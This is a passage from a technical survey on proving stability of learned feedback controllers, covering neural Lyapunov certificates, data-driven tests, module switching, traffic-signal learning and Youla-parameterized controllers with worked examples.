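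In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022) use a similar margin in continuous time and do exclude the resting point. An SMT solver checks the states outside a small ball, and a quadratic Lyapunov function covers the states inside it. The designer has to know the plant's linearised equations to find that function.

Their example of an oscillator with two state variables used 9 million samples. The required margin is

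1.249 × (0.0085 + (3.46 + 5.20) × 0.0005) ≈ 0.016,

and the solver checked for 0.02. The last factor, the distance to the nearest sample, is slightly too small. On a square grid of side 3, nine million points are 0.001 apart, so a state can be 0.0007 from the nearest one. The corrected margin is 0.018, which the proof still covers. Independent random samples would leave gaps of about 0.0024 and require a margin of about 0.037, so the proof would fail.

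Neither method includes a way to obtain the plant's Lipschitz constant. An algorithm can bound the constants of V and the model, because both are neural networks with known weights. Zhou and colleagues assume that the plant's constant is known from physics. Zhou, Quartz and colleagues also assume that it is known, and in one example they calculate it from the equations of the supposedly unknown plant. Measurements alone can't supply an upper bound, because the plant may change more steeply between two samples than anywhere in the data. Some plants have no such constant in continuous time, such as a motor with dry friction, because the friction reverses abruptly when the motor changes direction.

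### Stability tests from measured trajectories

For a linear plant, a short recording of states and inputs can replace the model. *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Coulson and Xu, 2026) considers x⁺ = Ax + Bu with unknown A and B and a known neural controller. If the plant has n states and m inputs, a noise-free recording of n + m steps determines A and B, provided that the recorded states and inputs vary independently. Its stability test puts the recorded data directly into a matrix inequality with a quadratic constraint for each neuron. With noise, many pairs (A, B) fit the recording, so the test searches for one quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all of them, including the true one.

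In their simulation, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons balanced a pendulum. Three time steps of data, or 0.06 seconds, were enough to certify a region of attraction with an area of 1.76. With a tiny amount of noise, the area fell to 1.42. For each state variable, the squared errors over the three steps had to sum to less than 0.0000005.

The method needs a reliable bound on the noise and a linear plant. The simulated pendulum was linear by construction, but the gravitational torque on a real pendulum varies with the sine of its angle. Recordings from normal operation may also vary too little. If the controller is nearly linear close to rest, the command is almost a fixed combination of the states, and the engineer cannot use the data to separate the command's effect from the plant's own motion. The engineer then has to add test signals before knowing whether the loop is stable.

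Hu and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear plants whose equations combine functions from a chosen list. Their certificate covers all dynamics consistent with the noisy measurements, but not a plant whose equations include a function missing from the list.

### Controllers designed on a learned model

Some methods prove stability for the model and then try the controller on the plant. Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory*, fit a model with a linear core and nonlinear input and output functions,

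x⁺ = Ax + BS_u(u),  y = S_y(Cx + DS_u(u)).

If the slopes of S_u and S_y stay between known positive limits, one matrix inequality gives a controller gain and another gives an observer gain. The observer's error decays exponentially and drives the controlled state, which itself contracts. The two form a cascade, so the whole system is exponentially stable.

This proof covers only the fitted model. Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues tested the pair on a simulated DC motor with an eight-state model, and the motor settled from all ten random starting speeds. The motor does not react to voltages below 0.4 V, so its response to small commands has slope zero. The assumption on S_u excludes a zero slope, so the model cannot match the motor near rest.

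The mismatch also creates the feedback path from plant to observer described in the first section, so the modules no longer form a chain. Proving stability for the motor would require a bound on this path and a small-gain condition.

A neural network that approximates model predictive control adds another error, the difference between its command and the exact one. Designers can treat this error as a disturbance on the command, like the rounding error discussed earlier, but they must then show that it never exceeds a fixed bound. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) state in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* that existing proofs of this kind with a deterministic guarantee require measurements of the full state.

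Xie and colleagues replace both the predictive controller and its observer with one recurrent network that sees only the measured output. Training penalises differences from the original commands and violations of

τV(x₂) + V(x₁) − (1 + τ)V(x₀) ≤ −S(x₀),

where x₀, x₁ and x₂ are successive states of the loop, including the network's memory, and S is positive away from rest. V may rise for a step, but (1 + τ)V(x₀) + τV(x₁) must fall. On a simulated chemical reactor the network took 0.06 milliseconds per command, against 193 for the original.

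A check of stability under measurement noise found no violation of the condition in 150,000 simulated runs. If more than one run in 10,000 violated it, the chance of seeing no violations would be below one in a million. This is strong evidence about the simulated reactor, but it provides little evidence about the effects of model error, because the original controller planned with the reactor's exact equations. Repeating the test on a real reactor would take almost 700 years if each run lasted 40 hours, as the simulated runs in the training data do.

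A second experiment measured the effect of the Lyapunov penalty, using an original controller that looked only one step ahead. The network trained with the penalty stabilised 1,309 of 2,000 random starts, compared with 1,208 each for the original controller and a network trained only to imitate it.

### When the controller reaches new states

An error bound measured in one region may be far too small outside it. For the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + x³ from the section on certificates, the model x⁺ = 0.5x is off by at most 0.008 when |x| ≤ 0.2. With V = |x|, the plant should then end up within 0.016 of rest, and it does from any start in that range. The model converges to rest from every start, but the plant diverges when it starts at x = 0.8, where the model's error is 0.51.

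A proof therefore has to show that the state never leaves the sampled region. If the region contains every state with V ≤ r, the earlier condition for local certificates becomes ρr + L_Vε + ψw_max ≤ r. In the first example of this section, with no disturbance, r must be at least 0.4. Model error and disturbances both add to the left side, so for a given r, a less accurate model reduces the largest disturbance the proof can allow.

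Retraining makes this harder, because a new controller may visit states that the old one avoided, so the old data have few samples where the new error matters. A statistical guarantee such as that of Xie and colleagues also applies only to runs drawn from the tested conditions. *LILAD* (2025) trains an adaptive model together with a Lyapunov function. It reports that the two satisfy the stability conditions for most training samples, and that performance on new samples and tasks remains uncertain. In *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), a learned certificate helped cut tracking error by up to half, but only when operating conditions matched those in training.

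### Replacing and switching modules

Switching between stable modules can produce an unstable system, even if every model is exact. The chain from the first section, x⁺ = 0.5x + 4y and y⁺ = 0.5y, and its mirror image, x⁺ = 0.5x and y⁺ = 0.5y + 4x, are both exponentially stable. If a supervisor alternates between them at every step, the state grows about 16-fold every two steps, because each system amplifies the variable that the other has just enlarged.

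A minimum wait between switches restores stability, as it did for the controller swaps in the small-gain section. Suppose every version has overshoot constant 5 and decay rate 0.9, which holds for this pair. Then T steps without a switch multiply the distance from rest by at most 5 × 0.9^T, which is below 1 when T is at least 16.

| Steps between switches | Largest factor per interval | Guaranteed average rate per step |
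|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | none |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 0.946 |
| 64 | 0.006 | 0.923 |

For this pair, six steps between switches are enough. The bound requires 16 because it allows for the worst direction at every switch.

The shortest safe wait gives little protection against disturbances. If a disturbance adds at most b to the distance within an interval, the distance at the switching times can build up to b/(1 − 0.93), or about 14b. With 32 steps between switches, it stays below 1.21b.

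In a network, the waits between updates can add up. If ten modules are updated separately, the network goes through ten switches in the time each module goes through one. Updating them all together gives a smaller bound on the total increase in the composed function max V_i/ξ_i. If no V_i jumps by more than a factor of 5, neither does the maximum, so the bound for ten simultaneous updates is the same as for one. Every configuration that runs must still pass the small-gain test.

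A waiting time helps only if each new version has a valid certificate. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) states that its certificates apply to a fixed learned policy and that stability during updates and exploration needs additional analysis. Adjusting the old certificate may not produce a valid one. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* identifies fine-tuning the Lyapunov function after the reward changes as a failure mode and recommends training a new one from scratch.

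### A guarantee for every learned setting

A designer can avoid repeated proofs by restricting what learning may change. Suppose the toy plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u has the controller u = −kx, and a network sets k at every step to a value between 0.3 and 2.1. Then 1.2 − k lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so V = |x| shrinks by at least 10% a step for any k in that range. The network can therefore be retrained or switched at any time without a new proof. If the plant's true coefficient on x is anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25, V still shrinks by at least 5% a step.

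*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) proves a result of this type for road networks. In max-pressure control, each intersection gives a green light to the movements with the greatest pressure, which is roughly upstream congestion minus downstream congestion, scaled by how many vehicles can pass. One version measures congestion from road detectors' vehicle counts, and another from the travel times of connected vehicles. A learned policy sets the weight of each version at each intersection, and the weighted pressures determine the signal.

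The stability theorem holds for any weights, provided that the policy does not use information from the future. Any mixture of the two pressures satisfies the same kind of Lyapunov inequality as each one alone. A change of weights can raise the Lyapunov function only by a bounded amount, because each road holds a limited number of vehicles. The queues waiting to enter the network can grow without limit, but they contribute to the function in the same way for all weights. In the previous example, by contrast, a switch could multiply the distance from rest by five, however large that distance already was.

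In experiments on a 45-intersection network in Qinzhou, China, the learned weights reduced average delay by 15.6% compared with the detector version and by 8.6% compared with the connected-vehicle version. The best fixed weights did about 7% worse than the learned ones. On a network not used in its training, the policy's average delay was only 2.4% higher than that of a policy trained on that network.

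The theorem guarantees that the long-run average number of vehicles stays finite, but it gives no exponential rate and does not limit any one driver's delay. It assumes a constant average demand that some admissible signal plan could serve with capacity to spare. Retraining the policy does not affect the guarantee, but a lasting rise in traffic can violate the demand assumption, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

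## Learned controllers that respond to prediction errors

In the traffic example, training could not break the stability guarantee because the learned weights only mixed two controllers that both had it. The Youla construction allows much more general learning. The designer keeps a base controller that stabilises the plant and runs an observer that predicts each measurement. A learned module Q receives only the prediction error (measured output minus predicted output) and adds a correction to the base controller's command. If the plant is linear and the observer's model is exact, every stable Q gives a stable loop.

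The result is much older than its use with neural networks. In *A Method to Teach the Parameterization of All Stabilizing Controllers*, Kučera traces it to papers on linear systems from 1971 to 1979, including Kučera's own and Youla's. In *Feedback controller parameterizations for reinforcement learning*, Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake (2011) tried four linear controller forms on a model of a flexible robot arm. Learning worked very poorly with some natural choices, while the Youla form had advantages in robustness and performance.

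### Why the learned module is not in a loop

Take a linear plant with disturbance w and measurement noise v:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v.

The observer keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it with the prediction error ỹ = y − Cx̂:

x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + Lỹ,  u = −Kx̂ + Q(ỹ).

Q seems to be part of a loop, because its correction moves the plant, which changes the measurement that Q receives next. But subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives, for the estimation error e = x − x̂,

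e⁺ = (A − LC)e + w − Lv.

The term Bu has cancelled. Q's correction moves the plant and the prediction by the same amount, so it has no effect on ỹ = Ce + v. The state then obeys

x⁺ = (A − BK)x + BKe + BQ(ỹ) + w.

Disturbances drive e, e drives Q, and e and Q both drive x, but x does not affect e. The modules therefore form a chain, and the whole system is stable for any stable Q with a finite gain, as long as K and L make A − BK and A − LC stable.

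For the toy plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with K = L = 0.7 and a noise-free measurement of x, the equations become

e⁺ = 0.5e + w,  x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.7e + Q(e) + w.

A constant push of 0.1 moves the state by 0.48 without Q. With Q(ỹ) = −1.2ỹ, the state returns to zero despite the push. With Q(ỹ) = 100ỹ, the loop is still stable, but the same push moves the state by about 40. The construction guarantees stability, but the amount of amplification depends on Q, and the designer can cap it by giving Q a prescribed gain.

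A common alternative, residual reinforcement learning, adds a learned correction that depends on the measurement itself. In the toy example, a correction of cy multiplies the state by 0.5 + c at each step. The loop is therefore stable only for c between −1.5 and 0.5, and training can easily push c outside that range.

### Which controllers the construction includes

Every stabilising controller of a linear plant can be reproduced with a stable Q. To reproduce a given controller, Q can contain a copy of it and a copy of the observer. Q rebuilds the measurement as Cx̂ + ỹ, computes the command that the given controller would send, and outputs the difference between this command and −Kx̂. The two copies obey the same equations as the given controller's closed loop, with ỹ in place of the disturbances, so Q is stable if that closed loop is.

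Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, prove both directions for nonlinear Q. For a linear plant, a contracting Q with a finite incremental gain always gives a closed loop with the same two properties, and every controller that achieves such a loop corresponds to a Q of this kind. They also prove that recurrent equilibrium networks, which are contracting for any weights, can approximate any of these Q arbitrarily closely for bounded inputs. Ordinary gradient training can therefore search the whole set of these Q without leaving it.

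### A nonlinear plant that loses contraction

The same holds for a nonlinear plant if the sensors measure its whole state exactly. The observer can then predict the next state from the last measured one, so the prediction error equals the latest disturbance, regardless of Q. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara and colleagues prove that the loop contracts for every contracting Q with a finite incremental gain, if the base loop has the same properties.

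If part of the state is hidden, the observer has to predict from its own estimate. The command may still cancel from the error equation, but the nonlinear terms in x and x̂ generally do not, and both depend on past commands. Barbara and colleagues give a one-state example:

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u − η + w,  x̂⁺ = 0.5|x̂| + u − η,

u = Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0),  ỹ = x − x̂.

Here η is a known reference signal, set to zero below. The plant is stable on its own, so it needs no base controller. The plant and the observer both contract, because each step at least halves the distance between any two trajectories with the same inputs. Q has no memory and a Lipschitz constant of 5.

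The prediction error obeys ỹ⁺ = 0.5(|x| − |x̂|) + w. The right side equals 0.5ỹ + w when x and x̂ are both positive, and −0.5ỹ + w when both are negative. Q's command can push both x and x̂ across zero, which changes the next prediction error and closes a loop.

With a constant disturbance w = 2, two starts lead to different behaviour:

| Step | x, starting from x = 0, x̂ = −1 | x, starting from x = −1, x̂ = 0 |
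|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | −2.75 | −6.75 |
| 3 | −0.38 | −8.38 |
| 4 | −2.19 | 6.19 |
| 5 | −0.97 | −1.47 |
| 6 | −1.73 | −9.30 |
| Long run | settles at −1.44 | repeats −0.92, −9.33, 6.31 |

The first trajectory comes to rest and the second oscillates forever, so the loop does not contract even though every module does. An engineer who tested only the first initial condition would not see the oscillation.

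This problem arises only when the disturbance is large enough. If |w| stays below 0.25, the prediction error eventually falls below 0.5, where Q's output is zero, and all trajectories merge.

The example is also somewhat artificial. Its sensor measures x exactly, so an observer that predicted 0.5|y| + u − η would restore contraction. The example shows what can go wrong when an observer has to rely on its own estimate, but we can't infer from it how often real plants with hidden states behave this way.

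### What the disturbance bound still guarantees

The trajectories in the example stay bounded, as they would for any stable Q with a finite gain. The proof assumes that the observer reproduces the plant exactly if it starts from the true state and there are no disturbances. The real plant then follows the observer's equation plus an extra term d at each step, whose size is at most |w| plus a multiple of the measurement noise.

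The plant and the observer are therefore two trajectories of one contracting system with the same commands and measurements, except for the pushes. If the observer contracts with overshoot constant β and decay rate α, adding up the fading effects of the pushes, as in the earlier disturbance bounds, gives

|x_t − x̂_t| ≤ βα^t|x_0 − x̂_0| + βd_max/(1 − α).

The command u does not appear in this bound. Q can change the estimation error, but it cannot push the error beyond the bound.

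In the example, α = 0.5, β = 1 and d_max = 2, so the error ends up no larger than 4. Q's output then lies between −17.5 and 0. In an undisturbed run with the same reference η and a correct estimate, Q's output is zero. The two runs differ by an input of at most 15.5 per step, so the gap between them ends up no larger than 15.5/(1 − 0.5) = 31. The oscillation in the table reaches 9.33.

Barbara and colleagues prove this in general and call the property d-tube contraction, meaning that disturbed trajectories converge to a tube around the undisturbed one. The bound on the tube's radius is proportional to the largest disturbance and grows with Q's Lipschitz constant. Inside the tube, two trajectories under the same disturbance may not converge to each other. Without disturbances, all trajectories converge to each other exponentially, even if the observer starts with a wrong estimate.

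The guarantee amounts to input-to-state stability (ISS) around the undisturbed trajectory, but not incremental ISS. A designer can therefore use its gain in an ordinary small-gain proof for a larger network, but cannot treat the loop as a contracting module.

### Limiting the learned module's gain

Reducing Q's Lipschitz constant μ enough restores contraction. Let γ bound the change in prediction error per unit change in Q's correction. If the rest of the loop contracts, the small-gain condition μγ < 1 ensures that the whole loop does too. In the example, a lasting change of 1 in the command moves x and x̂ by at most 2 each, so it changes the next prediction error by at most 0.5(2 + 2) = 2. The loop therefore contracts for any Q with a Lipschitz constant below 0.5, but the example's Q has a constant ten times that limit.

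Even when the plant is linear, an inexact model creates the feedback path from plant to observer mentioned in earlier sections, and this path also limits Q's gain. Suppose the toy plant is really x⁺ = 1.3x + u + w but the observer still uses 1.2. The error equation becomes

e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.1x + w.

With Q(ỹ) = kỹ, the loop is now stable only for k between −7.7 and 1.3, whereas with an exact model it was stable for any k. If the coefficient is wrong by 1%, the range widens to about −63 to 20, so Q can react more strongly when the model is more accurate.

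The set of controllers that the construction covers also changes for nonlinear plants with hidden states. Barbara and colleagues prove that if the observer is a model of the plant plus a correction that depends on ỹ, the construction still includes every controller whose closed loop contracts with a finite incremental gain. But it also includes controllers, like the one in the example, that have only the tube guarantee. Limiting Q's gain excludes these controllers but may also exclude some whose loops contract.

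Fujimoto and Sugie (2001) had already used observers to build a nonlinear version of the Youla-Kucera parameterization in *Youla-Kucera Parameterization for Nonlinear Systems via Observer Based Kernel Representations*. According to Barbara and colleagues, most such earlier work aimed only at stability around a known resting state.

### Training experiments

Wang and colleagues trained controllers for a linearised model of a cart that balances a pole, with ten random seeds per design. A recurrent equilibrium network in the Youla form reached the lowest cost. One training pass with 140 neurons took 0.18 seconds, compared with 36.76 seconds for an earlier method that restores stability by solving a semidefinite program after each update. Every type of network did better with the prediction error as its input than with the measurement, even those without a stability guarantee, so some of the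 benefit comes from the choice of input rather than the guarantee.

In *React to Surprises*, Barbara and colleagues tested whether controllers trained on 100-second runs stay stable in longer ones. The plant was a classic two-state linear example in which the best controller is very close to the boundary of instability. The Youla controllers converged smoothly to nearly the lowest possible cost. Controllers that applied the same kind of network to the measurement instead never came close to that cost. Two of these, taken after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, looked stable over 100 seconds but were unstable in longer runs. The Youla controllers remained stable in the longer runs at every stage of training.

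Another experiment used a reward that penalised only the size of the commands, so it gave no incentive to stabilise the plant. Sending no commands would have minimised the penalty but left the three-state plant unstable. The learned controllers greatly reduced the penalty, and the loop stayed stable.

The most demanding test gave the controller an inexact model. A cart had to balance a ten-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumed 0.2 kg. Barbara and colleagues bounded the gain from Q's correction to the prediction error over this range and capped Q's gain accordingly. They also added a filter that let Q react more strongly to fast changes than to slow ones. The resulting controllers stayed stable for all masses in runs eight times as long as the training runs. They performed nearly as well as a conventional fixed-design controller given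 the true mass. A standard recurrent network that received the measurement performed well for most masses but became unstable for light poles.

With the same kind of filter and the chosen settings, the small-gain condition allowed a gain about 230 times as large from the prediction error as from the measurement. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers applied the gain cap to a module that received the measurement. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might also have produced stable controllers without any of this structure.

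The evidence for nonlinear plants with hidden states is weaker. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) simulates a steel ball held up by an electromagnet and a pendulum on a rotating arm. The best learned controllers matched nonlinear model predictive control. A standard network that received the measurement did slightly better than the Youla form on the pendulum but worse on the ball.

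In the same tests, a tighter cap on Q's Lipschitz constant worsened performance in normal operation but usually let the loop withstand larger false sensor signals. On the pendulum, the loop was less robust under the tightest cap than under a looser one, so the cap needs tuning.

The stability theorem in the 2023 paper assumes no unknown disturbances, so it does not cover these simulations, which included random noise. The pendulum's base controller also switches between two rules at 30 degrees from upright. If the command jumps there, the controller violates the theorem's requirement that all functions have a finite Lipschitz constant.

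These plants had at most four state variables. For a larger machine, finding the base controller and the observer may be the hardest part. The contraction results require the base loop to contract at every state, and proving this for a nonlinear plant takes the methods of the earlier sections. Under this construction, the same proof still holds if the reward, algorithm or run length used in training changes.

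### Controllers that stabilise only near rest

Engineers can usually design a linear controller that works near the target, but they rarely have one that works everywhere. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, starts from such a local controller. The plant is in continuous time, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with an exact model and a fully measured state. The controller runs

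x̂̇ = f(x) + g(x)u − s(x − x̂),

and its command is Kx̂ plus the output of a learned module with internal state q. Subtracting this equation from the plant's gives ė = s(e), so all the terms in f, g and u cancel. The designer chooses s to make this error decay.

The learned module must be exponentially stable near rest on its own, and it may respond to x and x̂ only when they differ. Near rest, the parts again form a chain from e to q to x, so a suitably weighted sum of their Lyapunov functions proves stability, as for modules in series. Furieri also proves the converse, that every continuously differentiable controller that makes the resting state locally exponentially stable has this form, for any K that stabilises the linearised plant.

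"Local" means that some region of attraction exists, but the theorem does not say how large it is. Take the plant ẋ = x + u with u = −2x + cx³, which gives

ẋ = −x + cx³.

This controller belongs to the set for every c, but when c is positive, the state returns to rest only if it starts within 1/√c of rest. Training that raised c from 1 to 100 would shrink this distance from 1 to 0.1 without violating any condition of the theorem. At c = 100, a constant push of 0.04 would drive the state from rest to infinity.

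Furieri compared this design with two ordinary networks, one recurrent and one without memory, each added to the same linear controller. The task was to move a cart with an upright pendulum to a target while keeping the pendulum's tip clear of two obstacles. Each design had about 7,300 parameters and was trained five times. The new design reached a lower training loss in fewer episodes than either alternative, although the recurrent network eventually reached a similar minimum. The network without memory failed in one run because of instability, and its loss rose sharply in two more.

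These runs started about two units from the target, and the theorem does not guarantee that such starting points lie within the region of attraction. Furieri suggests estimating the region with a separate certificate, such as a neural Lyapunov function. Training can change the region, so the designer would have to repeat the estimate for each new version of the controller.
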